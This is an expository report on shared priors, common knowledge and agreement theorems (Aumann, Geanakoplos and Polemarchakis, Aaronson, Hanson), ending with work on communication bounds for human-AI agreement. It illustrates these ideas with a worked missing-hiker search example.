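# Shared priors and shared models between people and AI systems

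## What a map, a prior and a shared model are

A shared model is a description of the world that two or more agents hold in common and use to predict events and coordinate their actions. Here, an agent is anything that forms expectations and uses them to choose actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists, philosophers and linguists have long studied what people must have in common before they can coordinate, and how much each must know about what the others have in mind. AI systems also form predictive models of the world, largely from records that people left, and people increasingly reason with their help. It is an open question whether people and AI systems use the same model, whether either can tell, and whether they ever build one together.

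### Map and territory

The Polish engineer Alfred Korzybski supplied the best-known image for the relation between a description and the thing it describes, that of a map and its territory. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, an essay on the map-history site Mapping as Process, transcribes the December 1931 lecture in which he introduced it. Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east, but Korzybski imagined a map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw. A traveller who relied on that map would go astray, however finely it was drawn.

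Korzybski concluded that a map is not the territory, and that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's, meaning that the same relations hold among its parts. Mapping as Process recounts how the popular slogan kept only the first conclusion. In 1939 the linguist S. I. Hayakawa restated the idea without the condition of similar structure, and held that people can make maps of maps indefinitely, with or without any relation to a territory. The condition is worth keeping, because without it nobody could call one map better than another. Mapping as Process also fairly criticizes Korzybski for treating a map sometimes as a whole language and sometimes as a single text. Here a map is a particular description that an agent uses, whether on paper, in a head or in a computer.

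Most maps are also part of the territory they describe. The philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on English ground, which would have to contain a picture of itself, which would contain another, and so on forever. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a more practical form of this problem. An agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world, so it cannot store an exact copy of it. Its map can also change what it maps. In their example, the builders of a road see a map of its final route and deliberately build a different route, so no map they see can be accurate, even though nothing about the road is hidden.

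### World models and ontologies

A world model is an agent's internal representation of the states of its environment and how they change, which the agent uses to predict or plan. Unlike a road map, it lets the agent simulate what would happen next. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that surveys more than 400 works, describes the core idea as predicting the next state from a current state and an action. A chess player who thinks "if I take the knight, she takes my bishop" is using a world model.

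Researchers mean different things by "world model". A specialist in computer vision may judge a world model by how faithful its generated video looks, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward) asks whether it improves an agent's decisions. Chu and colleagues therefore propose sorting systems by what they can do. A predictor forecasts one step ahead. A simulator chains such steps into long sequences that stay coherent, respond sensibly when someone changes an action, and obey the laws of the domain. An evolver revises its own model when its predictions keep failing. The scheme is not an agreed standard, but it shows that systems can have world models to different degrees. Experiments must determine which degree today's systems reach.

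A model's ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories it uses to describe the world. One searcher in the hills may think in numbered grid squares and another in streams, ridges and paths. Both descriptions can be correct, but the first searcher can't place the remark "he kept to the stream" on their map until someone works out which squares the stream crosses. Ontologies also differ in level, as when one model contains tables and chairs and another contains atoms. Demski and Garrabrant call it an "ontological crisis" when an agent discovers that a better description of the world doesn't include the things its model or its goals refer to. They suggest that people can usually keep their values through such discoveries because those values concern higher-level things, such as friends, whom people still care about after learning about quarks.

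### Priors, posteriors and Bayes' rule

An agent is seldom certain which map is right, and probabilities express how it divides its belief among the candidates. A prior is the probabilities an agent assigns before it takes a given piece of evidence into account. A posterior is the probabilities it assigns after updating on that evidence. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

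Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. P(h) is the prior and P(h | e) is the posterior. The likelihood, P(e | h), is the probability of getting this evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(e) is the average of the likelihoods over all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

Suppose a hiker is missing, and the rescuers' map divides the area into nine squares, numbered row by row from 1 to 9. The hiker is in exactly one of them, and all nine are equally likely, so each has a prior of 1/9. A river cuts off the bottom row, squares 7 to 9. A ranger who watched the only bridge all day reports that the hiker did not cross. The likelihood of this report is 1 if the hiker is in any of squares 1 to 6, and 0 if the hiker is in any of squares 7 to 9. The probability of the report, P(e), is therefore 6 × 1/9, or 2/3. The posterior for each of squares 1 to 6 is 1/9 divided by 2/3, which is 1/6, and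 the posterior for each of squares 7 to 9 is 0. The six squares share the bottom row's lost probability equally because the report is equally likely for each of them.

Most evidence is less decisive. Suppose a team searches the bottom row in place of the ranger, and finds nothing, but would overlook a hiker there half the time. The likelihood of this report is 1/2 for squares 7 to 9 and 1 for the others, so P(e) is 5/6. A rescuer who knows how often the team misses a hiker gets posteriors of 1/15 for each square in the bottom row and 2/15 for each of the rest. A rescuer who thinks the team is infallible gets 0 and 1/6 from the same report. Both rescuers began with 1/9 on every square, but they had different beliefs about how reports come about, and a full prior includes those beliefs as well.

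"Prior" is a relative term, so the 1/6 probability after the ranger's report is the prior for the next clue. But no clue can raise a probability that started at zero. If the hiker took a bus home, rescuers who gave all their probability to the nine squares will only keep moving it among those squares. The assumption that the prior gives the truth some probability is called realizability. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world cannot count on this assumption. Such an agent can still predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis, falling behind by at most a fixed amount. But its estimates of latent variables (quantities that nobody observes directly but that explain observations, as the hiker's position explains the footprints) may be bad, so good predictions are weaker evidence of a good map than they seem.

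### Common priors and common knowledge

Two agents have a common prior if they hold the same prior, so that any difference in their later beliefs comes only from a difference in their evidence. For example, two rescuers, Ines and Tom, both start with a probability of 1/9 on each square. If only Ines hears the ranger's report, she puts 1/6 on square 1 while Tom stays at 1/9, and the report accounts for the whole difference. If Tom had instead started with half his probability on square 4 and the rest spread evenly over the other squares, with no evidence for that choice, they would still disagree after sharing all their evidence. Once both had the ranger's report, he would put 8/13 on square 4 and she would put 1/6 on it.

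Economists usually make the strong assumption that people have a common prior. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have personal tastes but are so reluctant to let them have personal probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each individual. Having a common prior also doesn't imply knowing what it is. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, observes that the usual argument for the assumption supports only the claim that rational agents update on the same prior, not that they know what this prior is.

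Common knowledge is a separate concept. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from the weaker condition that everyone knows the fact. Suppose each student in a class has heard privately that the instructor will be late. They all know it, but each may think she is the only one who does. Once a student says it aloud to the class, they also know that the others know, and that the others know that they know.

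The extra levels affect what people do, as a puzzle in the same entry shows. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not her own, so both know that at least one person is messy, but neither can tell whether she is messy herself. The cook then announces that at least one of them is messy, and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. At the second, both reach for a napkin, because each has reasoned that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped her own face at the first ring. Both already knew that someone was messy, but until the cook spoke, neither could be sure that the other knew it, and the inference depends on that.

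*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Nobody works through an infinite list of thoughts about thoughts, but the philosopher David Lewis had offered a finite substitute in 1969. He argued that a public event, which everyone can see that everyone has seen, gives them all reason to believe each further level. The parties must also know that they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information" (Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If people draw different conclusions from an announcement, they may share little beyond its words. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because what a group holds in this way need not be knowledge and may be false. Whether anyone ever attains common knowledge in the strict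 sense is still disputed, and theorists have developed approximate versions for ordinary life.

### Three grades of sharing

"They share a model" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to separate three. This working division was made for this report and isn't standard in the literature.

Two agents have matching models when their models agree in content, whether or not either agent knows it. Ines and Tom, on opposite sides of the hill, each receive the ranger's report in a private message, and both now assign a probability of 1/6 to each of squares 1 to 6. Their maps are identical, but Ines doesn't know whether Tom got the message. She can't confidently leave squares 4 to 6 to him, because he might spend the afternoon in square 8.

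Ines and Tom have mutually known models when their models match and each can rely on the other knowing that they match. This is weaker than common knowledge in the strict sense, but it is enough to act on. If the ranger reports over an open radio channel and Ines and Tom each hear the other acknowledge the report, they can divide the six squares without further discussion. Still, neither has added anything to the map or changed the other's view of it. If the ranger dozed off for an hour at the bridge, both have the same error in their models, and nothing they have done so far would reveal it.

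To build a model together, each agent must contribute something that changes the other's model, and the two must find and fix mismatches. Ines reports a boot print in square 4. Tom replies that the rock she describes is in square 7 on his copy. They compare landmarks, find that her sheet is one row out, and correct it. The print now lies beyond the river, so Tom in turn stops trusting the ranger's report. Both end with a map that neither had at the start, and both know how they arrived at it.

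None of the grades guarantees truth, since two people can work carefully together and still be wrong. Each grade also applies only to a particular question. Ines and Tom may match exactly on where to search but have quite different views of how long a hiker survives in the cold.

### AI systems as map-makers

If an AI system takes Tom's place, it is not obvious which of these descriptions still applies. One reason to treat this as more than another case of two agents comparing what they know is the claim that AI systems are a new kind of map-maker. According to this claim, the AI systems that people now consult don't survey the ground themselves but learn mostly from maps that people have already made, such as their books, reports, photographs and arguments. They learn from more of these than any person could read, and then answer the people who made them.

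If that is right, each part of it affects a different grade of sharing. Learning from human records should make matching models more likely, because the system learns human categories along with human facts. But its model could also become what Hayakawa described, a map of maps that has lost touch with any territory. The scale makes mutual knowledge harder to achieve, because a person cannot survey what went into the system's model and so has little basis for relying on a match even where there is one. Because the system responds to people, it could help them build a shared model. People who act on its responses also change the world that its map describes, so the map is part of the territory, like the map that the road-builders could read.

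The claim is best treated as a hypothesis, because there are reasons to doubt it. Encyclopaedists and atlas-makers have always compiled the work of others, and any large library holds more than one person can read, so any novelty would have to lie in combining the two. Some AI systems also learn more directly from the world. The systems that Chu and colleagues survey include robots that learn by handling objects and laboratory programs that run experiments and revise their models based on the results. The theory of common priors gives the first exact account of what would follow if a person and an AI system did start from the same map.

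## How a common prior brings two agents to agree

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that their probabilities for an event differ. This holds even if they never share their evidence and neither knows what sort the other has. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the proof takes only a few lines once the definitions are in place. Those definitions are demanding, and much of the later argument is about whether any real pair of agents satisfies them.

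### The theorem and its proof

Aumann uses an information partition to describe what an agent knows. The partition divides all the possible states of the world into cells that don't overlap, and the agent learns only which cell contains the true state. She knows an event if it holds in every state in that cell.

In another version of the search for the missing hiker, there is no ranger, and Ines and Tom both start with a probability of 1/9 on each of the nine squares. Ines then learns which row of the map the hiker is in, so her cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Tom has a phone company's record that shows only whether the hiker is in squares 1 to 4, squares 5 to 8, or square 9. Each knows what kind of information the other has, but not its content. There are huts in squares 3 and 4, and both want to know how likely the hiker is to be in one of those squares. The hiker is in fact in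 square 1. Ines knows the hiker is in the top row, so her probability is 1/3. Tom knows the hiker is in one of the first four squares, so his is 1/2.

Aumann gives a finite test for common knowledge. The test builds a set M, starting with the true state. It adds every state in the same cell of Ines's partition, then every state that shares one of Tom's cells with any state already in M, and keeps alternating between the two partitions until nothing new appears. An event is common knowledge exactly when it includes all of M. From square 1, Ines's top row adds squares 2 and 3, Tom's first cell adds 4, Ines's middle row adds 5 and 6, Tom's second cell adds 7 and 8, and Ines's bottom row adds 9. M is therefore the whole map, and nothing about the hiker's position on it is common knowledge yet.

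Now suppose it is common knowledge that Ines's probability for an event E is a, and that Tom's is b. Every one of Ines's cells inside M must then lead her to the same number, a. For each such cell C,

P(E and C) = a × P(C)

Her cells don't overlap, and together they make up M, so adding these equations gives

P(E and M) = a × P(M)

The same steps with Tom's cells give P(E and M) = b × P(M). Both a and b therefore equal P(E | M), so a = b.

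Each premise supports a particular step. Ines's and Tom's equations use the same P because the two agents have a common prior. The cells' probabilities can be added because the cells don't overlap. Each posterior is the ratio of the two probabilities in the first equation because both agents update by Bayes' rule. Finally, a and b are constant throughout M because they are common knowledge.

Two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Ines can work out that Tom's probability is 1/2, because her whole row lies inside his first cell. Tom can work out that hers is 1/3, because she would arrive at 1/3 in either the top row or the middle row. But Tom can't be sure that Ines knows his probability. As far as he knows, the hiker may be in square 4, in which case Ines would know only that the hiker was in the middle row, and could not tell whether Tom's probability was 1/2 or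 0. Aumann gives a four-state example in which one agent is likewise unsure whether the other knows their probability.

The proof also shows that the agents agree on P(E | M), the probability an outsider would assign if she had the same prior and knew only what was common knowledge between them. In *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Leifer and Duarte (2022) state this for any number of agents and show that the argument carries over to quantum theory and to more general theories of probability.

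Two agents can agree in this way without pooling what they know. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin in private and consider whether the coins match. Whichever side each person sees, they give a match a probability of 1/2, and this is common knowledge. Yet if either said which side came up, the other would know whether the coins match. The two people have mutually known models of this one probability, but they are far from building a model together.

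### Reaching agreement by announcing probabilities

Aumann's theorem describes a situation in which the agents' probabilities are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a 1982 paper by the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis, showed how two agents can reach that situation by taking turns announcing their current probabilities for the event. The listener learns from each announcement by discarding every state of the world in which the speaker would have announced a different number, a rule that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis restate in *Rational Dialogues* (2023).

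Ines speaks first and announces 1/3. She would also have announced 1/3 if the hiker were in the middle row, but in the bottom row she would have announced 0. Her announcement therefore rules out squares 7, 8 and 9. Tom had already excluded those squares, so he learns nothing new about the hiker. But it is now common knowledge that the hiker is somewhere in squares 1 to 6.

Tom announces 1/2. If the hiker were in square 5 or 6, the phone record would have narrowed Tom's possibilities to squares 5 to 8, Ines's announcement would have narrowed them further to 5 and 6, and he would have announced 0. His announcement of 1/2 therefore rules out squares 5 and 6. Ines had already excluded them, but it is now common knowledge that the hiker is in one of squares 1 to 4.

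Ines announces 1/3 again, but this time Tom can infer more from it. If the hiker were in the middle row, Tom's announcement would have left Ines with only square 4, and she would now be certain that the hiker was in a hut square. Since she isn't, Tom can rule out square 4. For the first time he learns something about where the hiker is, and his probability falls to 1/3.

Tom announces 1/3. This rules out no squares, because he would have announced 1/3 in any of the three that remain. M has shrunk from the whole map to the top row, where both probabilities are equal and common knowledge.

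Ines kept her estimate, and Tom adopted it once he had worked out what she must have seen, so they did not meet somewhere between 1/3 and 1/2. They ended with the same estimate they would have reached by sharing their information, though the coin example shows that this won't always happen. Their agreement also doesn't mean they found the hiker, who is not in a hut square.

The same reasoning works with any finite number of states. Each announcement either refines the listener's partition or leaves it unchanged, and agents can refine partitions of a finite set only finitely many times. Once neither agent's announcement would reveal anything more, both probabilities are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

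What an agent should infer from another agent's probability depends on how much evidence lies behind it. In Aumann's illustration, two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's chance of landing heads. One sees a single toss land heads and puts 2/3 on heads for the next toss, while the other sees a single toss land tails and puts 1/3 on heads. If each knows that the other saw one toss, they both move to 1/2 as soon as they exchange probabilities. But someone who saw three heads and a tail would also arrive at 2/3, and someone who saw one head and three tails would arrive at 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, each may at first give more weight to their own tosses. They will then need to exchange probabilities again, though the theorem implies that their probabilities will still end up equal.

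The route to agreement can look odd. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a conversation in which two rational agents exchange the number 1/4 four times and then both jump to 3/4. They prove that almost any finite series of announcements could begin a rational exchange, given a suitable prior and partitions. The only restriction is that if one agent announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. They find this comforting in polarized times, because a transcript of people talking past each other doesn't prove that anyone is irrational. But it also makes the theory hard to test. When an ordinary argument ends in disagreement, observers who don't know the speakers' priors and information can learn little about whether the theory's premises hold.

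### How many messages it takes

*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows that two agents with a common prior can approximately agree without exchanging an impractical number of messages. Aaronson had suspected that honest people might disagree because the process of reaching agreement, though it must end, could take longer than a lifetime. Suppose the agents take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability. To agree within ε, with probability at least 1−δ, they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. This doesn't depend on the number of possible states, so agents who know a great deal may need no more messages than agents who know very little.

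For a loose standard, let ε and δ both be 1/4, so that the agents' estimates are within 25 percentage points of each other with probability at least 3/4. Then 1/(δε²) is 64. It is 1,000 if both are 1/10, and a million if both are 1/100. A bound "of order" 1/(δε²) omits constant factors. For agents who announce their exact estimates, Aaronson proves the bound with a constant of 1, so these figures are upper bounds on the number of messages needed. For agents who send only "high", "low" or "medium", his proof gives a constant of 3,072, which he didn't try to reduce. This raises the bound for the loose standard from 64 messages to 196,608.

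The proof tracks the average square of the estimates, taken over all the states and weighted by the prior. After hearing Ines's estimate, Tom has his own information and whatever her number conveys. The average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared gap between the two. In the nine squares, for instance, the average square is 2/27 for Ines's first announcement and 3/27 for Tom's reply. As long as the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε² to the average square. Since the estimates never exceed 1, their average square can't either, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

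The bound has limits. To agree exactly, the agents may have to exchange everything they know. The probability 1−δ also comes from their common prior, so they have no guarantee of agreeing quickly if the true state is one that both considered very unlikely. And the calculations may be much harder than the conversation. Aaronson designs a procedure that agents with limited computing power could follow. Its running time doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is 262,144 even for the loose standard. Aaronson admits that the procedure isn't practical, though he expects improvements. He still concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, which seems optimistic given the running time.

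Aaronson also uses the theory to show how strange these conversations are. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. According to Aaronson, Alice should expect her reply to move Bob, on average, to 90%. This is true as an average over all the situations in which she would have said 90%, which is all the message bound needs. But Alice's private knowledge can give her reason to expect a different answer. Ines, for example, knows when she first announces 1/3 that Tom will still answer 1/2. Even the averaged result is strange, because few people enter an argument thinking that an outsider who heard only their opening figure should expect the other side to adopt it.

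### Should rational agents have a common prior?

Aumann took the common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in 1967 and 1968 to analyse games whose players don't know each other's circumstances. A bidder at an auction, for example, doesn't know what a painting is worth to her rivals. Harsanyi treated such a game as if each player's private "type", such as a high or a low valuation, were first drawn at random from one distribution that all the players accept. Each player learns her own type and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the others' types. This turns uncertainty about other people into uncertainty about a random draw, which economists already knew how to analyse.

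Harsanyi also defended the common prior as a principle of rationality. In Aumann's summary, he held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was still defending this view in 1998, when he wrote that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". In 1976 he had also supported it with a practical example, the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. He observed that this makes sense if the experts are indirectly exchanging information, but not if they have different innate priors.

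Theorists also have a practical reason to assume a common prior, since without it they could explain any behaviour by giving people convenient priors. But *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior, and results on agents with slightly different priors support the paper's position.

Morris saw Aumann's theorem as a reason not to assume common priors. If people had common priors, he argued, they could never publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. An assumption that rules out such disagreement will fail to explain important features of the world. Aumann had already granted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, but he thought the evidence inconclusive, since even people who respect each other's judgement may suspect each other of systematic bias.

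In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that each of them updates by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that each of them updates only on truths. If any one of these assumptions is suitably weakened, people with a common prior can have common knowledge of each other's probabilities and still differ. In Lederman's cases the agents share a prior, update correctly and learn only truths, but they lack common knowledge of some of this. Two scientists with the same training could therefore disagree for decades without either having an eccentric prior.

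A related result supports the same conclusion. For any finite model in which the agents' priors differ but allow the same states, theorists can build another model with a common prior that reproduces what the agents believe, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any chosen finite level. Evidence about real people only ever covers a few levels of belief, so it can't show that they lack a common prior. These replies defeat Morris's argument as it stands. But if people can share a prior and still disagree in public, showing that two agents share one is not enough to predict that they will agree.

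The economist Robin Hanson answers Morris's question about personal tastes and personal probabilities in the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. He argues that calling an event unlikely means something different from calling it unimportant, so people aren't free to vary the two in the same way. This is a good reason not to treat a probability as a taste, but it doesn't show that rationality allows only one prior, since a question can have a true answer and still allow more than one reasonable first guess.

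In a 1998 comment, which Aumann answered in the same journal, Faruk Gul questioned when people were supposed to have held the common prior. In a card game, all the players have the same information before the deal. But Ines and Tom never went through a stage like that, before they had learned anything, so it is unclear what it means to say that they had the same beliefs at that stage.

Defenders can answer by restating the assumption in terms of present beliefs. Suppose Tom again favours square 4 for no reason, giving it probability 8/13 while Ines gives it 1/6, and they consider an even-money bet of one pound on that square. Tom expects to gain 3/13 of a pound by betting on it, and Ines expects to gain 2/3 of a pound by betting against it. They can discuss this openly and both still want the bet. In finite models, a common prior exists exactly when it can never be common knowledge that every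 party expects to profit from a bet that only moves money among them. The assumption therefore has a definite meaning even if the earlier stage is fictional. But this doesn't explain why rational people must satisfy it, and people do make bets like this one.

### Hanson's argument about the origins of priors

If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference. Aaronson, following Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?*, suggests tracing it backwards. If the cause was that they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and the teachers count as evidence. Repeating this step with each earlier influence leads back to their genes. Neither can then easily say why she should trust a belief she would not have had with different DNA.

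Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turns this worry into a formal argument. Standard models treat everyone's prior as common knowledge, so an agent in such a model can't be uncertain about how she came to have hers. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage at which she doesn't yet know which priors she and the others will receive. At this stage she has a pre-prior, which assigns probabilities both to events in the world and to the ways in which nature might hand out priors. Hanson requires her actual prior to be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the news of who received which prior. He calls this condition pre-rationality. For two agents it is

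q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here q is the first agent's pre-prior, p₁ is her prior, and p₂ is the other agent's prior.

Suppose a coin toss made Ines an optimist, with a prior of 0.7 that a hiker lost in these hills survives the night, and Tom a pessimist, with a prior of 0.3. Had the coin landed the other way, their priors would have been swapped. Pre-rationality requires Ines's pre-prior to give survival a probability of 0.7 if she is the optimist and 0.3 if she is the pessimist. But the coin had no connection with the hiker's chances, so her pre-prior should give survival the same probability in both cases. Ines therefore can't consistently accept this account of the coin, keep 0.7 and 0.3 as her possible priors, and be pre-rational.

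Pre-rational agents with different priors must therefore disagree about where those priors came from. Each must believe that her own prior would have been different only if the events it concerns had been more or less likely. She must also believe that the other agent's prior has no such connection to the events' likelihood, except to the extent that it varies with hers. Hanson doesn't assume that the agents share a pre-prior, because the argument depends only on whether each agent's own beliefs are consistent.

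Hanson considers two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite. If they attribute their disagreement to different priors, neither can also believe that nature was just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior, whatever the size of the universe. Yet the usual scientific accounts of human differences imply this symmetry. For example, if there is a gene for optimism, a woman is no more likely than her sister to inherit it in situations where optimism is justified.

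The weakest point in the argument is pre-rationality itself. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on Hanson's paper, calls it "not clearly right" but grants that it would strongly support the common prior if it were. Bayes' rule specifies how an agent should move from one set of probabilities to another, but it doesn't require her to justify the first set from a standpoint she never occupied. Any judgement she makes about the process that formed her must also rely on some prior of her own. If Ines learns that a coin made her an optimist, pre-rationality implies that something is wrong with her beliefs, but it doesn't determine whether she should move to 0.3, 0.5 or some other number.

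Hanson can reply with an example from the philosopher William Talbott. If you learned that an experimenter had altered your brain to make you firmly believe that fleas sing, it would be irrational to keep that belief. The example is persuasive for a single belief, which you could assess using all your others, but less so for a whole prior, because you would have nothing left to assess it with. Hanson's argument doesn't prove that rational agents share a prior, but it makes it harder for two people to end a dispute by saying that their priors differ, since each then has to explain why hers is the better guide.

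### Where human disputants fall short

People fail some of the theorem's other premises. They don't reliably update by Bayes' rule. Aumann cites the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two years earlier, and reports Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. Aaronson adds that people often misjudge themselves, and cites a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves above their average colleague. Someone who overrates herself will give too little weight to a colleague's probability even if she handles her own evidence well.

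An exchange of probabilities also depends on honesty and trust. Tom learned something from Ines's second announcement of 1/3 only because he believed that she meant it and that she had understood his own announcement. People sometimes argue for sport, as Aaronson notes, or exaggerate their opinions, and a listener who suspects this can't tell which states an announcement rules out.

Even honest people may miss what an announcement implies. Geanakoplos points out that they often take a signal at face value. A shopper can easily add up the prices in her basket, but she won't infer from them what the weather must have been around the world. People also tend not to notice when nothing happens. Aumann's proof requires each person's information to form a partition, and in these cases it doesn't. In the hiker example, the decisive clue was that Ines's number had stayed the same. If Tom had listened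 only for changes, he would have stayed at 1/2.

Groups of people also polarize in directions they could have predicted. A standard Bayesian can't expect her own probability to move in a particular direction, because if she did, she should have moved it already. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts that people polarize predictably but gives up some standard Bayesian assumptions to argue that this doesn't make them irrational. If he is right, some of the people who fail the theorem's premises are still reasoning rationally.

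People may also fail the common prior premise, but this is harder to establish, partly because a common prior covers more than it seems to. Aaronson observes that two people with a common prior would assign the same probabilities to every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. Suppose a witness says she saw the hiker "near the stream". Ines takes this to mean within fifty metres and Tom within half a mile, although neither has any evidence about how the witness talks. They may have agreed on every square of the map until then, but they never had a common prior, and each will misjudge what the other's next number rules out.

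## Agreement between people and AI systems that start from different priors

Two honest and rational people can share all their evidence and still disagree if their priors differ slightly. Changing one detail of the search for the missing hiker shows this.

### The nine squares with unequal priors

Ines again knows which row the hiker is in, and Tom has the phone record, which narrows the hiker's location to squares 1 to 4, squares 5 to 8, or square 9. The hiker is still in square 1. Ines and Tom take turns announcing their probability that the hiker is in one of the hut squares, 3 and 4. Ines still starts with 1/9 on every square, but Tom now gives square 3 twice the weight of any other, so he starts with 1/5 on square 3 and 1/10 on each of the rest. Both priors are common knowledge.

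| Announcement | Reason | Squares left |
|---|---|---|
| Ines: 1/3 | One of the three squares in her row has a hut. In the bottom row she would have announced 0. | 1 to 6 |
| Tom: 3/5 | Squares 1 to 4 have weights 1, 1, 2 and 1, and the hut squares account for 3 of the 5. In square 5 or 6 he would have announced 0. | 1 to 4 |
| Ines: 1/3 | In square 4 she would now be certain, and would have announced 1. | 1 to 3 |
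| Tom: 1/2 | Squares 1 to 3 have weights 1, 1 and 2, and square 3 accounts for 2 of the 4. | 1 to 3 |
| Ines: 1/3 | Tom's last announcement told her nothing new. | 1 to 3 |

The announcements rule out the same squares as when the priors were equal. Ines and Tom now have the same evidence, but she stays at 1/3 and he stays at 1/2, however many times they repeat these numbers.

Bayes' rule explains why. Evidence multiplies an agent's odds on one square against another by the ratio of the likelihoods, and Ines and Tom agree about the likelihoods. Tom began with odds of 2 to 1 on square 3 against square 1, and Ines began with even odds. Nothing they learned distinguishes these two squares, so their odds haven't changed. Talking lets them pool their evidence, but it doesn't remove the difference in their priors. To agree, they would need evidence that distinguishes the remaining squares, such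 as a look inside the hut in square 3.

Ines could interpret Tom's announcements only because she knew his prior. If she had thought he shared hers, she would have expected him to announce 1/2 or 0, and she could not have explained 3/5 by any square on the map.

In 2013 the game theorist Ziv Hellman introduced a measure of how far apart two agents are in this respect. Their prior distance is the smallest total change in beliefs that would give them a common prior. When each agent has a single prior, it is the sum of the differences between the two priors over all the states:

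ν = Σ |P₁(s) − P₂(s)|

Ines's and Tom's priors differ by 8/90 on square 3 and by 1/90 on each of the other eight squares, so their prior distance is 16/90, or 8/45. This distance is 0 when two priors are identical and 2 when no state is possible under both.

### How much communication agreement takes

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree when they have no common prior. Some earlier theories of how an AI system could learn what people want don't address this question. One is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an AI system both pursue the person's goal but only the person knows it. Nayebi observes that this theory implicitly assumes a common prior.

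In Nayebi's framework, N agents, some people and some AI systems, consider M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and an objective that scores each state between 0 and 1. The score might measure how helpful or how honest an answer is. In the hiker example there are two agents, one task and nine states, and the score is 1 for the hut squares and 0 for the others. Each message is the sender's current expectation of the score. Nayebi compares these messages to the ratings, preferences and safety flags that people supply when companies train AI systems. The agents agree if, for every task and every pair of agents, the pair's expectations are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1−δ. Because this is agreement about expected scores, agents can reach it without agreeing on how likely each state is.

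The agents first exchange messages until they can construct a common prior, then follow a version of Aaronson's procedure for agents who have one. To construct the prior, they look for a single distribution that could have produced everyone's current beliefs. Suppose a smaller map has only three squares. Ines can't tell square 1 from square 2 and thinks them equally likely, while Tom can't tell square 2 from square 3 and thinks square 3 twice as likely. A prior of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 on squares 1, 2 and 3 fits both their beliefs. Ines may really have started with 1/3 on each square, but the constructed prior would have led her to the same current beliefs.

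Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

For two agents and one task, the bound is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²). The first term covers finding a common prior, and the second covers agreeing once the agents have it. If ε and δ are both 1/10, the second term is 10,000 for any task. But the first term grows with the number of states, which doesn't appear in Aaronson's bound. The map has only nine states, while a task whose states differ in 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion. The bound has the same order if the agents send only "high", "medium" or "low".

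The nine squares show a problem with the first stage. After the exchange, neither Ines nor Tom can tell squares 1, 2 and 3 apart. She thinks squares 1 and 3 are equally likely, and he thinks square 3 is twice as likely as square 1. The only distributions that fit both views give these three squares no probability, yet the hiker is in one of them. Nayebi's proof uses a lemma that if the agents haven't yet agreed, enough further messages will always refine at least one agent's partition. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version, also needs the partitions to keep getting finer. But Ines's and Tom's partitions have stopped changing while their probabilities are still 1/6 apart. With ε and δ both at 1/10, they haven't agreed, because even Ines's prior gives these three squares a probability of 1/3. The upper bound therefore seems to need a further condition.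 Either the agents' evidence must eventually separate the states over which their priors conflict, or the agents must be willing to change their priors without evidence.

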